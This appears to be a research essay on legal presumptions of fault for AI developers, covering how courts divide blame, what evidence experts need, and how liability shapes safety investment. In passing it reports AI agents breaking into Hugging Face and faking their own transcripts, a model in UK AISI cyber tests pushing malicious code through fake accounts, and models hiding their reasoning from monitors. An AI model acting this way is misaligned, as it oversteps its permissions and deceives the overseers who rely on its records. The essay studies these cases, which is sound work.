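A presumption of fault establishes that the developer was careless, but not how careless. Suppose the developer tested its model properly and then lost the records, so it can't rebut the presumption. The jury knows that the deployer set no dose ceiling and that the clinician didn't check the dose. It has to weigh those known failures against an unspecified failure by the developer that never happened, so the share it assigns to the developer will have no basis in the evidence.

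How much that guess costs the developer depends on the rule for dividing the loss. If the jury assigns the developer 20 percent of the fault, it pays $200,000 under several liability but could end up paying $900,000 under joint and several liability. A legislature that adopts both a presumption and joint and several liability should therefore expect developers to fight much harder over the presumption.

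A presumption against the developer alone also gives the patient less reason to investigate anyone else, and little reason to spend money proving that a bankrupt firm was careless. The developer would have to prove it instead, possibly after the firm has closed and its records have disappeared. If it cannot, the fault is divided between the developer and the clinic alone. With the same two-to-one ratio between them, their shares become 67 and 33 percent, and the developer owes $666,667 under several liability, the same amount it would have owed if the legislature had chosen reallocation.

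This problem didn't arise in *Summers v. Tice*, because both hunters carried the same burden of proof. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests a similar rule for AI, based on the American law on cleaning up polluted land. Every company that contributed to the system would be liable for its share unless it could show why it should not be. The paper's reason is that when separate companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it, an injured person will find it very hard to prove what each contributed.

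Extending the presumption to the software firm makes sense, since the firm also holds evidence that the patient can't see. There is less reason to extend it to the clinic, whose records the patient can generally get. A statute could also limit the presumption to the patient's claim. The developer would have to pay the patient unless it proved it took care, but a company seeking contribution from another would have to prove that company's fault in the ordinary way. This would stop the clinic from using a rule meant for injured patients to reduce its share of the damages.

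### Evidence that would settle the shares

In a single case, the most useful evidence would come from testing each part of the system separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers and proposes that whoever controls the layer that failed should be liable. In the overdose case, an expert could enter the patient's chart 10,000 times into the bare model and 10,000 times into the firm's assistant. If the model made four tenfold dosing errors alone and 20 with the firm's instructions, most of the risk would have come from the firm. If a dose ceiling would have caught all 20, the case against the firm would be even stronger. These tests measure only causes, so the jury would still have to judge how unreasonable each party had been.

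Researchers could test whether a presumption distorts the shares in practice by running another jury experiment. They would treat the developer and deployer as separate companies, let participants deliberate in groups, and tell half of the groups that the law presumes the developer was at fault. If those groups gave the developer a larger share on average, even though the facts about the other parties were the same, the presumption would be distorting the shares, and the size of the increase would show how much a legislature needed to correct for it.

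Lawmakers would also need to know how often AI deployers fail to pay what they owe. Court and bankruptcy records could show this. If the firm in the dosing case could pay its $700,000, the patient would recover everything and the developer would end up bearing $200,000 under all four rules.

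## Whether a presumption would bring out evidence about the model

Under the ordinary rule, a developer can be better off with no records. Suppose it expects one $1,000,000 claim a year and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that full records would show it was careless. If it keeps the records and has to hand them over, it expects to lose $300,000. If it keeps none, the claimant must prove carelessness some other way, and if the chance of success is 5 percent, the developer expects to lose only $50,000. A presumption of fault reverses the incentive. Without records, the developer can't show that it took care and loses the whole $1,000,000, so keeping them cuts its expected loss by $700,000, to $300,000.

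This incentive covers only the evidence a developer needs to clear itself. To trigger the presumption, the patient must first show that the model received the right details and gave the wrong answer, which usually requires logs. A developer with the only copy would have a reason to delete the logs within days, even while keeping its test results for years. In the dosing case the firm and the clinic have their own copies, but someone who took advice directly from a chatbot may not. So a presumption of fault needs a separate duty to keep logs, or a rule like the EU's, under which a product that lacks legally required logging can count as defective.

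### Presumption, disclosure order and adverse inference

Besides a presumption, a court could use a disclosure order or an adverse inference. An adverse inference lets the court conclude that evidence the developer failed to keep or produce would have hurt the developer's case. How well each tool works depends on what happened to the developer's test records.

| Test records | Presumption of fault | Disclosure order | Adverse inference |
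|---|---|---|---|
| They show care | Developer produces them and wins | Patient sees them and probably loses | No effect |
| They show carelessness | Developer can stay silent and pay | Patient sees them and probably wins | Applies if the developer withholds them |
| The developer deleted them | Developer probably loses | Nothing to hand over | Depends on when and why it deleted them |
| They never existed | Developer probably loses | Nothing to hand over | Usually no effect |

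With a presumption, the patient in the second row gets compensation, but nobody outside the company learns what went wrong. The developer can also choose which test results to submit. If it tested dose calculations twelve times and only three of the tests found no errors, it could submit just those three. Only a disclosure order would reveal the other nine, so a presumption works better alongside disclosure than in place of it.

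Adverse inferences about lost records are hard to get. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them should have preserved them for litigation and meant to deprive the other side of them. If a developer routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and the patient first complains on day 40, the patient usually can't get that instruction.

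CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), a law firm's commentary from France, predicts that judges will find it tricky to apply the EU's presumption that a product is defective when the defendant withholds evidence. They will have to distinguish claims that fail for lack of proof from claims where the defendant has held evidence back.

### What an expert would need

Release decisions, test results and complaints help prove fault because they show what the developer knew and did. Logs and version records show what happened, including what the clinician typed and which version of the model answered. The model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) may show why it gave that answer.

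In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre worked through three invented accidents to see what an expert could prove with this evidence. They assumed that the defendant would cooperate and hand over its documentation, training data and logs.

In the first accident, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby's pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. An expert could check whether the pushchair appears on the robot's list of detected objects, and whether the raw sensor data look normal, which would help to rule out jamming. These checks might establish that the robot missed the pushchair and drove on. They would not rule out that the pushchair's brake was off and it rolled into the robot's path. The maker might also show that the same robot stops in an almost identical scene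 with slightly different light.

One possible cause is an update that made the robot less likely to treat something as an obstacle, because earlier versions had left too many areas uncleaned. Version records would show that change, and records of the release decision would show whether anyone had considered its risks. A court could find the maker careless on that evidence without knowing exactly how the robot processed the image of the pushchair.

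In the second accident, a child runs towards a delivery drone as it lands. The drone hits the child and then crashes into a parked car. If the child is missing from the drone's list of moving obstacles, that is evidence of fault or a defect, and a court might presume causation from it. If the child is on the list, the expert needs wind and light readings, rotor speeds, the planned route and the control commands to find out why the drone didn't abort the landing. But if the drone runs on a single model that turns sensor data directly into rotor commands, it may have no readable list, and the expert may find only correlations.

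A large language model is more like that last kind of drone. It has no list of drug concentrations for an expert to check. Testing the model repeatedly can partly make up for that if the developer still has the same version.

The third case involves a school robot that supports autistic children and keeps adapting to the children it meets, so it may no longer behave as it did when the maker sold it. The expert would need design documents and operating logs to show how its behaviour had changed and whether the maker could have foreseen the change. In one scenario, the robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and hits them. Test results for children with different skin tones would be good evidence of fault, even if nobody could reconstruct why the robot failed to perceive this child.

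Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should ease the burden on victims, but do not specify how. Their experts have the most trouble connecting a flaw to the accident, even when the defendant cooperates, so the study supports a presumption of causation more strongly than a presumption of fault.

### How far anyone can explain a single answer

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now puts more effort into work likely to improve safety within 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehaved. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writes that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year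 earlier.

The simplest evidence of why a model gave an answer is the reasoning it writes out beforehand, if the logs include it, but that evidence is getting weaker. Lindsey notes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model like these could arrive at 50 milligrams without writing down the step where it went wrong.

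Other methods examine the activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the match, the more information the description must have carried. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. In the dosing case, a description might suggest that the model had confused milligrams per millilitre with milligrams per vial. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, and an expert witness would have to do the same.

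An explanation can also sound convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Courts could therefore use an untrained network as a control. If an expert's method explains it as convincingly as the real one, the judge should exclude the explanation.

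For now, these methods can give an expert a good lead on why a model produced a particular answer, but they can rarely prove the cause.

### If the developer can't explain the answer either

Hardly any developer can reliably explain why its system gave a particular answer, so a rule that developers lose when they can't explain a harmful answer would be close to strict liability. The rule may seem fair because these companies sell systems they don't understand.

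A better rule would depend on why the developer has no explanation. If it kept the logs and the version of the model, and let the patient's expert test them, its ignorance should not count against it. If it threw away the means of finding out, the court should assume that the lost evidence would have helped the patient on that point. Keeping the weights is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model again takes expensive hardware, but only for the few claims that get that far.

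Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

Evidence about the company's precautions doesn't depend on explaining the model. OpenAI states in its report on the break-in, which Henry quotes, that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic described similar incidents of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It traced the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment and admitted a failure of operational security while it was still analysing the models' behaviour.

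A careful developer could use the same kind of evidence in its defence, without needing a theory of what the agents were trying to do. Claimants may find statements like OpenAI's harder to use, because American courts generally don't admit safety measures adopted after an accident as proof of negligence. Courts may still admit them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.

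Repeated tests can also show how often a model misbehaves before anyone agrees on why. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A court could learn a good deal about the risk of running that test again from the rate of about one run in five.

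### Evidence in the current lawsuits

The most informative ruling so far concerns chat logs. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI over the attack. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed.

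The claimants evidently already had the logs, since they had proposed redactions themselves, so the dispute was over whether the public could read them. The judge allowed narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT responded to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems is central to the case. She also dismissed OpenAI's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month.

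The part of the ruling on the Stored Communications Act could matter most for other victims. This federal law bars the providers it covers from disclosing what their users write, and it has no general exception for civil lawsuits. If it covered chatbots, people harmed by someone else's use of ChatGPT might be unable to get the conversations from OpenAI. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT, but OpenAI or another developer could present a stronger argument in a later case.

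Chat logs show what the user and the model wrote, but a negligence claim also depends on what the company knew. OpenAI had banned the shooter's first account in June 2025, and she opened another. Its internal records of that ban could be stronger evidence of fault than the conversations. Internal records could also be stronger evidence than the chats in the Florida State University case, where Law360 reported that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. Any record that its staff or software had flagged his account would test that defence.

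Public authorities have also had trouble getting documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Privacy is a real concern even when a company raises it for its own benefit. In September two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A duty to keep every log for years would expose more conversations to such reviewers, or to hackers. A narrower duty could require developers to keep a conversation only after someone reports harm or the company bans the account.

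Claimants with money can get evidence quickly. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over alleged theft of trade secrets, and by October the court had ordered expedited production of some documents. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that the judge called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken". He granted only part of Apple's request, but he let it question three individuals and representatives of two companies under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). An injured patient could make the same requests, but would need to know which records were at risk of being lost and be able to pay lawyers to argue about them.

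### Trade secrets and too many documents

A developer will often object that its test methods and weights are trade secrets, and courts already have ways to deal with this objection. A protective order can restrict documents to the other side's lawyers and experts and forbid them from using the information outside the case. For the dosing claim, the expert could send charts to the old version of the model on the developer's servers and see the answers without copying the weights. CMS explains that in the EU, confidentiality alone is not enough to block an order to disclose relevant information.

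CMS expects that manufacturers will disclose documents in bulk to avoid the presumption of defect. This volume of material could overwhelm claimants, although the directive lets courts require evidence to be presented in a form that people can easily understand.

Developers can struggle with the volume of logs too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR. In them it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. A court should therefore be wary of a sworn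 statement that a developer searched its logs and found nothing, unless the statement describes which logs the developer searched and how.

A court-appointed expert could help with both problems. Federal judges can appoint one under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and, in most civil cases, decide how the parties share the cost. The expert could choose the tests, run them under the protective order and report to both sides. The patient wouldn't have to pay for a complete investigation, and the developer would find it harder to present only its best results. But it is hard to find experts who understand these systems and don't work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them.

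### Outside assessors

Some independent investigators have already worked inside AI companies. Henry reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had tried to tamper with their records, and METR found small successful fakes in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

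A report like METR's could help a claimant who has no way of inspecting the developer's files. Its writers have no stake in the lawsuit, and they may see records before anyone loses or deletes them. But they see only what the developer shows them, and a court may exclude their report as hearsay unless one of them testifies. Assessors also tend to study dramatic incidents, so the patient in the dosing case is unlikely to find a report on decimal errors.

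The burden of proof could affect whether developers invite assessors. Under the ordinary rule, a critical report mainly gives claimants material they could not otherwise get. Under a presumption, the developer would have to prove that it took care, and a favourable report from an independent group would be much better evidence than a statement from its own engineer. A careful developer would therefore gain from letting assessors in before anything went wrong, though a careless one still would not.

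Assessors can certify only what their methods can establish. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective. An assessor's statement that nobody noticed a problem is therefore weaker evidence than a record of what the developer tested and changed.

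### The risk that developers test less

A test that finds a flaw also creates evidence that the developer knew about it. Under the ordinary rule, a developer that never tests its model on dosing can truthfully deny knowing about decimal errors, and the patient must prove that it should have tested for them. A presumption removes much of the advantage of not testing, because a developer with no tests has little evidence to offer in its defence.

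The larger danger under a presumption may be that developers keep fewer written records. Engineers might test the riskiest questions informally and record only the tests they expect the model to pass. Managers might ask staff to raise doubts in meetings instead of by email. Lawyers might commission the most worrying tests themselves, hoping that legal privilege would keep the results out of court. Broad disclosure makes this more tempting, since anything an engineer writes could become an exhibit.

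One answer is to give developers less choice about what they test and report. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) recommended legal duties to test models for capabilities that people could misuse and for unexpected behaviour, and to monitor, report and respond to harm after release. An agency would keep the duties up to date. If the law requires a particular test, a missing result is itself evidence of fault, and it is much easier to notice than a missing memo.

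In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps out of court the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for approved organisations, but it does not protect patients' original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect engineers' frank discussion of what went wrong while leaving test results, logs and release decisions open to disclosure.

### Testing experts on a known error

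Researchers could find out which evidence is worth obtaining by creating an error whose cause they know. They might train a model on mislabelled drug concentrations until it sometimes multiplied doses by ten, and write realistic company records in which the developer either had or had not skipped a reasonable check. Teams of experts would then investigate, some with only the logs, some with the test records and release decisions too, and some with the weights as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used a similar method, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the model's activations as text did better than those that could not, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

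If the teams with test records judged carelessness nearly as well as the teams with weights, courts could usually decide cases without the weights. If the teams with weights did much better, the law would have to require developers to preserve old models and let experts run them.

That experiment would not show whether a presumption changes which records developers keep. To find out, researchers would need to compare how long developers keep records and how many tests they record before and after a legislature adopts the rule, preferably alongside the same figures for similar companies elsewhere. Large developers may keep one set of records for the whole world, so studying smaller firms that operate in a single state or country would probably give the clearest answer.

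## Whether a presumption would make developers invest more in safety

A presumption of fault prevents injuries only if it leads developers to pay for safeguards they would otherwise skip, since better records alone don't make a model safer. Whether developers pay for a safeguard depends on how much it saves them in damages compared with what it costs.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test and retrain its model on dose calculations before release. Let *H0* be the harm it expects the model to cause without this safeguard, and *H1* the harm it expects with it. A developer that skips the safeguard is careless and has a chance *qn* of having to pay, so it expects to lose *qn* × *H0*. A developer that buys the safeguard spends its cost, *c*, and has a chance *qc* of having to pay for the harm that remains, so it expects to lose *c* + *qc* × *H1*.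 If it cares only about money, it invests when

*qn* × *H0* − *qc* × *H1* > *c*

Suppose the expected harm is $10 million without the safeguard (*H0*) and $4 million with it (*H1*), and the safeguard costs $3 million (*c*). It prevents $6 million of harm for $3 million, so it is worth having. But suppose that under the ordinary rule victims can prove so little that a careless developer has a 25 percent chance of paying and a careful one 5 percent. The safeguard then cuts the developer's expected damages from $2.5 million to $0.2 million. That saves $2.3 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't invest.

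| Rule | Careless developer's chance of paying | Careful developer's chance of paying | Damages saved by the safeguard | Does it invest $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 25% | 5% | $2.3 million | No |
| Presumption that careful developers can usually rebut | 80% | 20% | $7.2 million | Yes |
| Presumption that care doesn't help to rebut | 80% | 80% | $4.8 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, with every victim compensated | 100% | 100% | $6 million | Yes |

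In the third row, the developer invests in the safeguard even though the court treats careful and careless developers alike, because the safeguard reduces the harm it has to pay for. A presumption that is nearly impossible to rebut is therefore unfair to careful developers, but it can make models safer.

The 25 percent in the first row may be too high. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that the makers of self-driving systems escaped liability in most American cases. No jury held Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system until August 2025.

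A developer may also invest in safety to keep its customers. If the safeguard also kept $1 million of business from going to safer rivals, it would be worth $3.3 million to the developer under the ordinary rule, and the developer would buy it without a presumption. So a presumption adds little incentive where customers notice errors and leave, and it adds the most where the injured people aren't the customers, as in the dosing case.

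### Buying documents instead of safety

The developer may have a cheaper option than real care. Suppose $500,000 of paperwork (policies, risk assessments, a long report on testing) would cut a careless developer's chance of paying damages from 80 percent to 20 percent. Staying careless and buying the paperwork would then cost $2.5 million, made up of $0.5 million for the paperwork and $2 million in expected damages. Real care would cost $3.8 million, made up of $3 million for the care itself and $0.8 million in expected damages, so the developer would buy the paperwork and leave the decimal errors in the model.

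The presumption leaves victims worse off. A careless developer expects to lose $2.5 million under either rule, but under the ordinary rule all of it goes to victims. Under the presumption, victims get $2 million and the developer spends the other $500,000 on documents. So a presumption fails if developers can rebut it with documents alone.

Courts can prevent this without catching every careless developer who has good paperwork. Real care becomes the cheaper choice once such a developer has more than a 33 percent chance of losing, because $0.5 million plus 33 percent of $10 million is $3.8 million. The best way to raise the chance that high is to rely on evidence that is hard to produce without taking real care, such as a court-appointed expert's test of the model on charts that the developer has never seen. *Minimizing Errors, Maximizing Incentives (2011)* argues that, under negligence law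 in general, people decide how careful to be knowing that their liability will depend on the evidence of care they can later show a court.

The same arithmetic applies to presumptions in the developer's favor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models if they join a private oversight scheme. As an alternative to full immunity, it suggests a rebuttable presumption that these developers took reasonable care. If that presumption cut the chance of paying to 10 percent without the safeguard and 2 percent with it, the safeguard would save only $920,000 in damages. The scheme would have to require the safeguard and check that it worked, since the threat of lawsuits would no longer be enough to make developers adopt it.

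### Activity levels, vague standards and the cost of proof

The economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something risky and how much of it they do. Negligence law can get them to take care, but a careful party doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when deciding how much to do. A presumption of fault has the same weakness. With the safeguard in place, the model still causes $4 million of harm a year, of which the developer expects to pay $800,000. If the developer earns $2 million a year from medical use after the cost of the safeguard, it will keep selling the model for that use. Under strict liability it would lose $2 million a year, and would have to narrow the use, raise its price or stop. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much the model helps other patients.

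Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied what happens when nobody knows exactly what courts will count as reasonable care. Some careless parties escape liability, which weakens the incentive to be careful. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance of losing a lawsuit, so people may take too many. Both effects appear in the table. At 25 and 5 percent, the developer rejects a safeguard that is worth having. At 80 and 20 percent, it would pay up to $7.2 million to prevent $6 million of harm, for example by making the model refuse harmless medical questions. A clear standard would reduce both problems, but AI developers don't have one yet.

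Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analyzed the burden of proof in terms of cost. In a simple version of their argument, conclusive evidence exists and either side can pay to present it, but the side with the burden does so only when the evidence helps it. A burden on patients therefore costs money when the developer was careless, and a burden on developers costs money when they were careful. Suppose, as before, that the developer was careless in 30 of 100 cases, and that proving carelessness costs a patient $300,000 while disproving it costs a developer $400,000. The ordinary rule then costs $9 million (30 × $300,000) and the presumption $28 million (70 × $400,000). The presumption becomes cheaper only if a developer can prove its care for less than about $129,000 a case, which is plausible if it can use the same test records in all 70.

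This calculation assumes that patients can get the evidence if they pay for it, which is often untrue of a developer's files. In *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022) conclude that when claimants have trouble proving what happened, presuming negligence strengthens the incentive to take care and presuming its absence weakens it. The move from the first row of the table to the second is an example. Their later paper, *Presumption of Negligence* (2024), adds that presumptions affect how much people invest in ways of producing evidence, and proposes taking account of who is the "best discovery-bearer". That is plainly the developer for the record of how the model was tested, but more likely the clinic or the software firm for what the clinician typed.

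### When several companies could have prevented the harm

The calculation so far assumes that the developer bears the whole loss. If it expects to bear only a share, the damages it saves shrink in proportion. With several liability and the 20 percent share from the dosing case, the saving falls from $7.2 million to $1.44 million, and the developer no longer buys the $3 million safeguard. It would buy the safeguard only if it expected to bear at least 42 percent of the loss. A presumption can therefore fail to increase investment in safety because of how the law divides the loss, even if courts apply it perfectly.

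*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Shavell to argue that any party with no exposure to liability will invest too little in safety. In its example, the memory layer of an AI system causes an error. The human supervisor who approved the system's last step can be liable for that step, while the designer of the memory layer is not liable.

Making one party liable for everything doesn't solve the problem either. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) reviews two theoretical findings. William Landes and Richard Posner showed that joint and several liability gets everyone to take proper care if courts can observe care perfectly and everyone knows the standard, because nobody wants to be the only careless party and pay for the whole loss. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz found that this result fails under strict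 liability, and that generally no rule gets everyone to take the right amount of care once some parties may be insolvent.

Carvell and colleagues' own model shows why it is hard to give two companies the right incentive when either could have prevented the same injury. Suppose that either the developer's retraining or the software firm's dose ceiling would have prevented the whole of a $1,000,000 injury, and neither company took its precaution. To give both the right incentive, a court would have to charge each company the full $1,000,000, for a total of $2,000,000, which courts don't ordinarily do. If the court splits the loss equally, each company pays $500,000 and has too little reason to act. If the patient collects everything from the developer because the software firm has no money, the firm has no reason to build the ceiling.

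*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* suggests, as a rule of thumb for construction, that joint and several liability works better when one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can, and that proportionate liability may work better when the parties act independently. A developer is somewhat like a main contractor if it reviews how each firm uses its model, but not if it only sells access.

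### Models of the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety and then negotiates fees with the firms, which can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms lose money from accidents. The developer still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because the fee captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms.

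An extension makes the developer liable too, which can raise or lower safety investment. Investment depends on the service's value after unavoidable costs, multiplied by the accident costs that more safety training could remove. Suppose these start at 0.50 and 0.02, so the product is 0.010. If the new liability adds 0.05 of unavoidable cost and 0.01 of avoidable cost, the product rises to 0.45 × 0.03 = 0.0135, and the companies invest more. If it adds 0.20 of unavoidable cost and only 0.002 of avoidable cost, the product falls to 0.30 × 0.022 = 0.0066, and they invest less because the business has become less profitable.

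This is a good reason to let developers rebut the presumption by showing that they took care. Damages that a developer can avoid through better testing belong mostly to the second number, while damages that it must pay whatever it does reduce the first number.

Tsoy also finds that splitting existing liability between the developer and the firms changes only the developer's fees, which rise to cover its share. A presumption would do more than split existing liability, because it would let victims win claims that now fail. Tsoy's result also assumes that the firms can pay, and the firm in the dosing case can't.

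A rule that applies only to deployers might reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation (2025)* finds that weak safety standards for businesses that adapt a general-purpose model can make the final product less safe, whereas suitable standards for both them and the developer make it safer. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect, which Tsoy attributes to differences in how the two models handle costs, competition and bargaining. Both models analyse safety standards, so they are only indirect evidence about a presumption that applies to deployers alone.

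*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* identifies another reason for deployers to check their AI systems too little. A business that checks its system's work pays the full cost, but the tools and precedents it creates also help others. It checks less as the share of the harm it has to bear shrinks.

### Harm that no company could pay for

All these rules give a developer less incentive to invest in safety when the harm could exceed what it can pay, a problem Shavell also analysed. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion, and its model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $1 billion.

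| Rule | Expected damages saved by the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rule (25% and 5%) | $9 million |
| Presumption of fault (80% and 20%) | $28 million |
| Strict liability | $20 million |

The presumption triples the incentive, but the developer would still refuse to spend $50 million to prevent $1 billion of harm. A safeguard that limited the damage to $100 billion without making the catastrophe less likely would save the developer nothing under strict liability, since the company would go bankrupt either way. It would save the developer $24 million under the presumption, but only because a careful developer is less likely to be held liable.

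Negligence and strict liability both give injurers too little incentive to take care when they can't pay for the harm or when victims can't bring a valid claim. Deffains and Fluet (2012) consider whether social disapproval can help in these cases. It probably can for ordinary errors, but a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe has no reputation left to protect.

Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake, though no insurer is likely to cover $1 trillion. An insurer that inspected developers and charged careless ones more could restore some of the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* points out that this depends on the law, because the more harms a developer is liable for, the more its insurer has reason to prevent.

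Chen models AI-powered products and finds that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy. But liability can't produce fully efficient results when research is aimed at reducing extreme risks, and regulation that limits those risks may do better. For catastrophes, a presumption of fault could therefore only supplement rules that apply before release.

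### Evidence from births and accidental deaths

The closest real-world evidence comes from American states that changed their liability laws. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) used birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 to study how doctors responded. It compared births in the same county before and after a change in the law, adjusting for nationwide changes, a separate trend in each state, and the mother's age, education and race.

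One legal change limited joint and several liability to defendants who were at least 50 percent responsible. Caesarean sections then fell by about 7 percent and preventable complications by 13 percent. Complications that a doctor can't usually prevent, such as a breech birth, didn't change, which suggests that doctors were taking more care. Newborns' health scores didn't change either.

Currie and MacLeod argue that hospitals had been paying for doctors' mistakes, and that doctors had more reason to be careful once the law tied liability more closely to each party's own conduct. The timing supports this. Preventable complications rose in the year before courts struck down a reform, as one would expect if doctors knew that their current cases would fall under the old rule.

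Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect, raising caesareans by about 5 percent and preventable complications by 6 percent. Excluding some large states made the estimate for complications less certain.

Carvell and colleagues applied a similar method to American death certificates from 1981 to 2004. They left out car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. After states limited joint and several liability, other accidental deaths fell by 2.8 to 3.4 percent. If every state had done so, roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer people would have died each year. The effect was concentrated among young children and people over 65, and reached 4.6 percent for laws in force for more than five years. The researchers detected no effect on car deaths or overdoses, and no change in other accidental deaths during the two years before the laws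 took effect.

Other studies have mixed results. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review, describes a study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007 that also linked limits on joint and several liability to fewer preventable complications. But Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect on accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues say their own results differ mainly because they treated overdoses separately and allowed for each state's own trend. Those choices are reasonable, but their result depends on them, so its standard errors understate the uncertainty.

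Liability rules can also affect how often doctors operate, with mixed results for patients. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* found that surgery for torn shoulder tendons was 5 percentage points more common in states with joint and several liability, which the study classes as a lower-liability rule for doctors. The study compared different states, so something other than the law may explain the gap. A follow-up, *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability*, examined 67,966 older patients with a broken upper arm. In states with lower liability, each additional percentage point in the surgery rate was associated with a 0.32-point rise in successful treatment and a 0.21-point rise in deaths.

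### How far medicine carries over to AI

None of these reforms moved the burden of proof, and most of the main results concern which defendant pays. A presumption of fault would instead raise what a careless developer expects to pay, so the nearest comparison is with reforms that lowered what defendants expected to pay, such as damage caps and the rule that subtracts a victim's insurance payments from the damages. Results from both suggest that people take less care when they expect to pay less for carelessness. Carvell and colleagues found about 4.5 percent more accidental deaths after the insurance reform. But that effect faded after four or five years, and damage caps had no clear effect on accidental deaths, so this is moderate evidence at best.

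In the birth and accident studies, people seem to have taken more care after states *limited* joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror experiment, instead expect joint and several liability to make AI companies invest more in aligning their models, and believe this would justify slower deployment. Their experiment didn't test this, because it measured how people assign blame, not how companies respond to it.

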